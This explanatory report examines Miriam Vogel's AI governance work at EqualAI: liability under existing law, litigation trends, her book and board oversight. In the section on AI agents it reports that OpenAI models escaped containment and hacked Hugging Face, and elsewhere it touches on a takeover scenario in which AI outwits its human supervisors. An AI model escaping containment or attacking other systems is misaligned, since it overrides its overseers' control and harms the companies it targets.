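The retailer would discover both faults by asking Vogel's questions. The head of customer service would still have to decide, probably under pressure from colleagues who want the savings, whether a 3% error rate is acceptable and whether to launch in English while the retailer repairs the Spanish version.

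### Inclusivity and enforcement

Some conservatives objected to the politics of her programme. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For 'Inclusivity'*, which Conservative Daily News reprinted, drew on an interview she gave to the European New School of Digital Studies on 28 June 2023. In the interview, Vogel said AI could create more opportunity, jobs, education and inclusivity, and that the role of government and civil society was to "mandate what the expectations are." The article linked her remarks to her earlier work on bias and to EqualAI's role as a stakeholder consulted on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

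The article is mostly quotation and only implies its argument, that inclusivity gives officials a reason to intervene in how companies build AI. Vogel did favour some regulation, but the article is less convincing as evidence of a plan for government control, since in the same interview she wanted industry to play a role, and the framework she promoted most was voluntary. EqualAI did not respond to the publisher's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply came in 2024, when she told Nevala, "Like AI, regulation is a tool." She said it could be onerous or overbearing, but at its best it built trust and made expectations clear. Her remarks address a general dislike of regulation, but not the objection of a critic who accepts safety rules and thinks the state should not decide how inclusive a product must be.

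Others thought she asked too little of companies. At Brookings, Brian Holland, a Georgetown data science student, asked how anyone would enforce the boundaries the panel had been discussing, beyond lawsuits. "Fair point," Vogel said. She answered that the government should fill its vacant leadership posts and give its enforcement bodies enough resources. She added that the committee had agreed on little else so far.

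Her fellow panellist Susan Gonzales had already given some evidence for the student's worry. Gonzales described company leaders who announced their commitment to responsible AI a week after they had "decimated their ethical AI departments", and one corporate pledge that used "aspire to", "strive to" and "aim to" throughout. Vogel responded only by reminding the audience that the panellists were speaking as individuals.

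EqualAI answered the objection in its white paper by arguing that organisations could not wait for law and litigation to settle before adopting good practice. That is a sound reason for a willing company to start early, but an unwilling one can sign the principles, appoint an executive and carry on as before, and the framework gives outsiders no way to stop it. Vogel's stronger answer was that companies using AI already had legal obligations, whether or not they had adopted a framework.

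## Her case from existing law, board oversight and public trust in 2025 and 2026

Vogel first made her legal argument at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, when Alan Raul asked about harms such as hallucination. Speaking as head of EqualAI and not for NAIAC, she said AI was "not wholly new territory", because laws are supposed to cope with later inventions. A faulty AI system might raise a question of product liability or breach a contract. Civil rights and disability law applied to a hiring decision whether a person or a program made it. She wanted officials to clarify which harms existing rules covered, and then to write new rules for the rest.

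She developed the argument with Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and two others in *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (2024), published in a New York University law journal. The paper, which they called an introduction, covers consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, copyright and contracts. Some of their examples are cases that regulators had already won or settled without any special AI law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos it had promised to delete. The settlement required Everalbum to delete both the data and the algorithms it had built from those photos. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI.

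These cases show that existing law can be applied to AI companies, but they all depended on what a company had told its customers. Cases over what a model itself produces are harder to bring.

In Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (2024), Vogel said many companies believed that nobody was liable for their use of generative AI, or that only its makers were. "That's just dangerous," she said. In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it’s a mistake to think of AI* (September 2025), she called a significant increase in liability "a sure thing", given the potential harms and the "deep pockets involved". She accepted that the United States had few laws written for AI and that the relevant cases had only begun. But she said a company needs 18 months to two years to build a governance system, so one that waits for the courts will start too late.

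Her argument depends on someone enforcing the law. In April 2023 four federal agencies promised to act against bias in automated systems, and the journal article gave that promise some weight. In his executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. Bias in AI often takes that form. People can still sue on their own, but they have to find the money and the evidence.

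One such lawsuit came up on 21 November 2025 at a panel transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rules of AI*. A company lawyer in the audience wrongly said a California court had found racial bias in Workday's applicant-screening software. The judge had let the claims go forward, including a group claim about age, but had not decided whether the software discriminated. The plaintiff had sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software, which is hard to reconcile with Vogel's statement in 2024 that the user "will be found liable". Vogel did not go into the case, but she advised buyers to be suspicious of suppliers who promise a tool free of bias: "the more audacious the claim, the more concerned you should be."

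### Who could sue over a wrong answer

In a hypothetical example that is not Vogel's, a hardware store runs a chatbot on another company's language model. A customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to use together, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and the fumes injure the customer.

The customer could sue the store for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The store knew people would ask about chemicals, so it arguably should have tested the chatbot on those questions or blocked them. The customer's lawyer would have to show what reasonable testing looks like, but no settled standard exists. The customer could also argue that the store failed to warn that the chatbot makes mistakes. The store would point to the small notice under the chat box, and the court would have to decide whether that was enough warning.

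A claim against the model's maker would be harder. Under strict product liability, the customer would not have to prove that the maker was careless, but Vogel and colleagues list several obstacles:

- The court must accept that the model is a product. Strict liability does not cover services, and some courts have declined to treat AI as a product.
- The defect must have existed when the model left its maker. The store has since added its own instructions, and the maker may have updated the model.
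- The customer must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the industry has not agreed on what that would be.

Chatbots also vary their answers, so a customer who did not save the conversation may be unable to reproduce it and would need the store's records.

The store could in turn sue the maker for breach of contract, but it would probably lose if the maker had promised nothing about accuracy in the contract. The FTC could act if the store had advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of safety advice, though an FTC action might not pay the customer's medical bills.

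Vogel is right that existing law applies here, and the claim against the store is realistic. But a law can apply and still leave an injured person without a remedy. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and the harm done by its AI. That would have made the customer's case easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

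CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court for allegedly failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The plaintiffs need the court to accept that a chatbot company can owe a duty to people who may never have used its product. Caio Machado, the researcher interviewed, argued that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies.

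Scholars disagree about whether to adapt old laws or write new ones. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that some proponents of new laws want a dedicated AI agency, while others would adapt the rules that regulators applied to automated decisions on jobs, credit and housing before ChatGPT. Vogel's argument is strongest for these kinds of decisions. Dickinson, writing in a Harvard law journal, is more hostile to new legislation than Vogel. He argues that laws passed in fear of a new technology protect established companies and discourage experiments.

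Vogel does want some new rules. When a lawyer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked where court decisions would fall short, she called for a standard definition of an AI incident, clarity about whom in government to tell, and a national effort on AI education. These requests are modest, and none would help the injured customer prove a case.

### The sixfold increase in lawsuits

In November 2025, Vogel said in Washington AI Network's *Miriam Vogel Discusses New Book ‘Governing the Machine’ and AI Trust* that there had been "a six times increase over six years" in AI litigation. She expected it to "double and triple in the coming year."

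She gave no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from her own journal article, which took it from Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023) counts 110 AI-related cases in American courts in 2022, roughly seven times as many as in 2016. The journal article gives 6.5 times. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022, so almost all of the increase came before generative AI became widely known and is poor evidence about lawsuits over chatbots. Only one of the 110 cases was a tort case, the category that includes claims for negligence and defective products.

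Her forecast is easier to check, although trackers define an AI case differently. The consulting firm J.S. Held follows many kinds of AI disputes, and its figures appear in Ocean Tomo and in EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports the consultancy NERA's count of AI-related securities class actions, in which groups of investors sue. AI Law Wiki's *News AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) covers only federal district courts.

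| Cases counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 pace against 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disputes | 84 | 115 by 30 September | 1.8 times | Ocean Tomo, EconoTimes |
| AI-related securities class actions | 17 | 18 by 30 June | 2.1 times | Alston & Bird |
| Federal district court cases | 94 | 26 by about April | Too early to judge | AI Law Wiki |

At J.S. Held's rate, 2026 would end with about 153 new disputes, nearly double the 2025 figure but far from triple. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts slightly fewer investor lawsuits, 15 in six months, but also puts them on pace to nearly double. So Vogel was right about the increase and roughly right about doubling.

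The trackers differ even more about 2025. J.S. Held's count rose by 35% that year, the federal count more than quadrupled, and the firm Testudo's rose by 137%, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*. A forecaster who didn't choose a count in advance could find support for almost any prediction of growth.

Vogel also expected lawsuits to spread from copyright and trademarks to other areas of law. In Testudo's 2025 count, patent and copyright claims were still the most common. By October 2026, J.S. Held (2026) had reported a shift from disputes about how companies build AI systems to disputes about how those systems behave. That fits her prediction, though J.S. Held advises companies on disputes and so benefits from interest in the subject.

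Copyright litigation also shows how slowly courts work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In August 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge was still narrowing the claims, and the central one, direct copyright infringement, remained undecided. The delay supports Vogel's advice not to wait for the courts. It also weakens her suggestion that most AI regulation will happen in the courts, because a company can sell several generations of a product before a judge rules on the first.

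### The method in *Governing the Machine*

In October 2025, Vogel published *Governing the Machine* with Ray Eitel-Porter, formerly of the consultancy Accenture, and Paul Dongha of the bank NatWest. The book offers advice to companies that do not want to wait. It recommends that they agree on principles, assess the risks of each use of AI, put in safeguards to match, and then give staff the tools and training to apply them.

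Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes. Its principle might be that a doctor remains responsible for every record. In its risk assessment, the hospital would identify the risks of invented medicines and leaks of private information. As safeguards, it could require a doctor to approve each summary and keep the notes off outside servers. A useful tool would link every statement in the summary to its source sentence in the notes, and training would teach doctors to check those links even when they are busy.

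Much of this resembles EqualAI's 2023 framework. The book's most useful addition for generative AI is a list of nine categories of fear and risk, including hallucination, privacy, job losses and environmental damage. A company working through the list would have to consider false output separately, which Vogel's older question, "For whom could this fail?", did not require. The book also has three chapters on existing law and a set of questions for buyers to ask suppliers.

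At the Council on Foreign Relations, Vogel said principles were a good start but governance "cannot live as a PDF." She wanted companies to make a senior executive responsible for it and find out where they were using AI. She had earlier claimed that HR departments found they were using AI "100% of the time." Now she cited better evidence, a survey by the law firm Littler in which about 82% of HR leaders reported using AI in their systems. Only about 69% of chief executives and 48% of chief lawyers knew about it.

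An audience member asked about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Vogel said people should not minimise this fear or put it ahead of all others, and that it was one of the nine categories. Her example of a safeguard was a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and can step in. This does not address Soares's concern that a system could outwit its supervisor. She also said that leaving humans out of an automated system violated the EU's AI Act, but the act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems.

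### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by searching files, sending messages and buying things. Vogel's public comments on agents are few and general. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she said the speed and scale of AI made monitoring harder. Another panellist, Laura DeNardis of Georgetown University, described a hacking campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

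Vogel's most recent comments came in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns* (Revell, 2026) reports her view that governance, AI literacy and accountability were critical as companies raced to deploy AI without enough oversight. She had recommended all three for chatbots.

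Oversight needs adapting for agents. A doctor can read a summary before signing it, but nobody can approve each of the hundreds of actions an agent may take in an hour. The company has to decide beforehand which accounts the agent can use, which actions need a person's approval, and who can shut it down. Having a named owner, as Vogel insists, helps with those decisions, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which was the victim of another company's models.

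### What EqualAI asks of boards

In January 2026 EqualAI addressed company directors, who supervise executives on behalf of shareholders, in its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*. The playbook, which includes comments from partners at the law firm WilmerHale, is based on directors' legal duty to make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for spotting serious legal risks and reporting them upwards. Courts have usually held directors responsible only for systemic failures, but EqualAI warns that recent cases put more emphasis on ignored warning signs.

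EqualAI wants directors to begin with an inventory of the company's AI, including tools that staff use without permission, and to rank each use by risk. The board then decides who will oversee AI, possibly a special committee or a chief AI officer if the company uses it heavily. Directors should check that management has procedures for approving, monitoring and retiring systems, using the NIST framework as a guide. They should also arrange training for themselves and the staff, give employees and customers a way to report problems, and sometimes meet without management.

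The NIST framework is still voluntary, but some states have begun to give it legal weight. EqualAI points to a California law that requires large developers of advanced AI to explain publicly how they incorporate national and international standards. Following the framework may also help a company show a court that it acted in good faith.

EqualAI uses two surveys to argue that boards are unprepared. In Deloitte's 2025 Governance of AI Survey, 66% of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. The respondents included executives as well as directors, so this is partly managers' opinion of their boards. A 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) found that 18% of boards had an established plan for educating directors about AI. The NACD also found that 62% of directors set aside time for full-board discussions of AI, up from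 28% in 2023, but only 23% of boards had checked where their company was using it.

The playbook also advertises EqualAI's own tools and certification in boxes headed "EqualAI Advantage", and its closing pages invite readers to enrol and become members.

### Whether governance increases trust and use

Vogel now presents governance mainly as a way to make money from AI. In Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI’s President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, from about March 2026, she predicted that companies would come to see governance as "competitive infrastructure" instead of a compliance task. She argues that clear rules lead employees and customers to trust a system and therefore use it more, which earns the company a return. She told the Washington AI Network that companies were spending millions on AI without seeing gains because they had not done this governance work.

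This is plausible inside a company. An employee who is unsure whether it is safe to put a client's contract into a chatbot may avoid the tool altogether, and a clear rule would remove that doubt.

Vogel is more confident than her evidence justifies. She gave Partnership on AI the example of an unnamed company that had set up oversight early and could reassure its board, investors and regulators when a competitor had a serious incident. She did not say whether its customers trusted it more or its staff used AI more. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she cited a 2025 McKinsey poll in which a chief executive's involvement in AI governance was among the strongest indicators of high returns from generative AI. This is a correlation, and a chief executive who takes an interest in AI governance probably also gives AI projects more money and attention, either of which could explain the returns.

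Other figures she cited count against her claim that people will not use AI they do not trust. She said that in some surveys 80 to 90 per cent of companies reported using AI, while in some only 11 per cent reported having controls or a framework. She also cited a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more afraid of AI than excited about it. Adoption has outpaced both governance and trust. Her claim may still hold for how well companies use AI once they have it. Researchers could test this by comparing similar companies before and after they introduced governance, measuring how much staff used the tools and what the company earned from them.

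Vogel's own experience is not conclusive either. A consultant in the same audience said clients were reluctant to pay for governance staff. Vogel replied that EqualAI's corporate members had "self-selected" and were not representative. When someone from Dell asked which AI providers governed themselves best, she named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, all of which she works with through EqualAI's certification programme, and then praised its members, including Verizon and PepsiCo.
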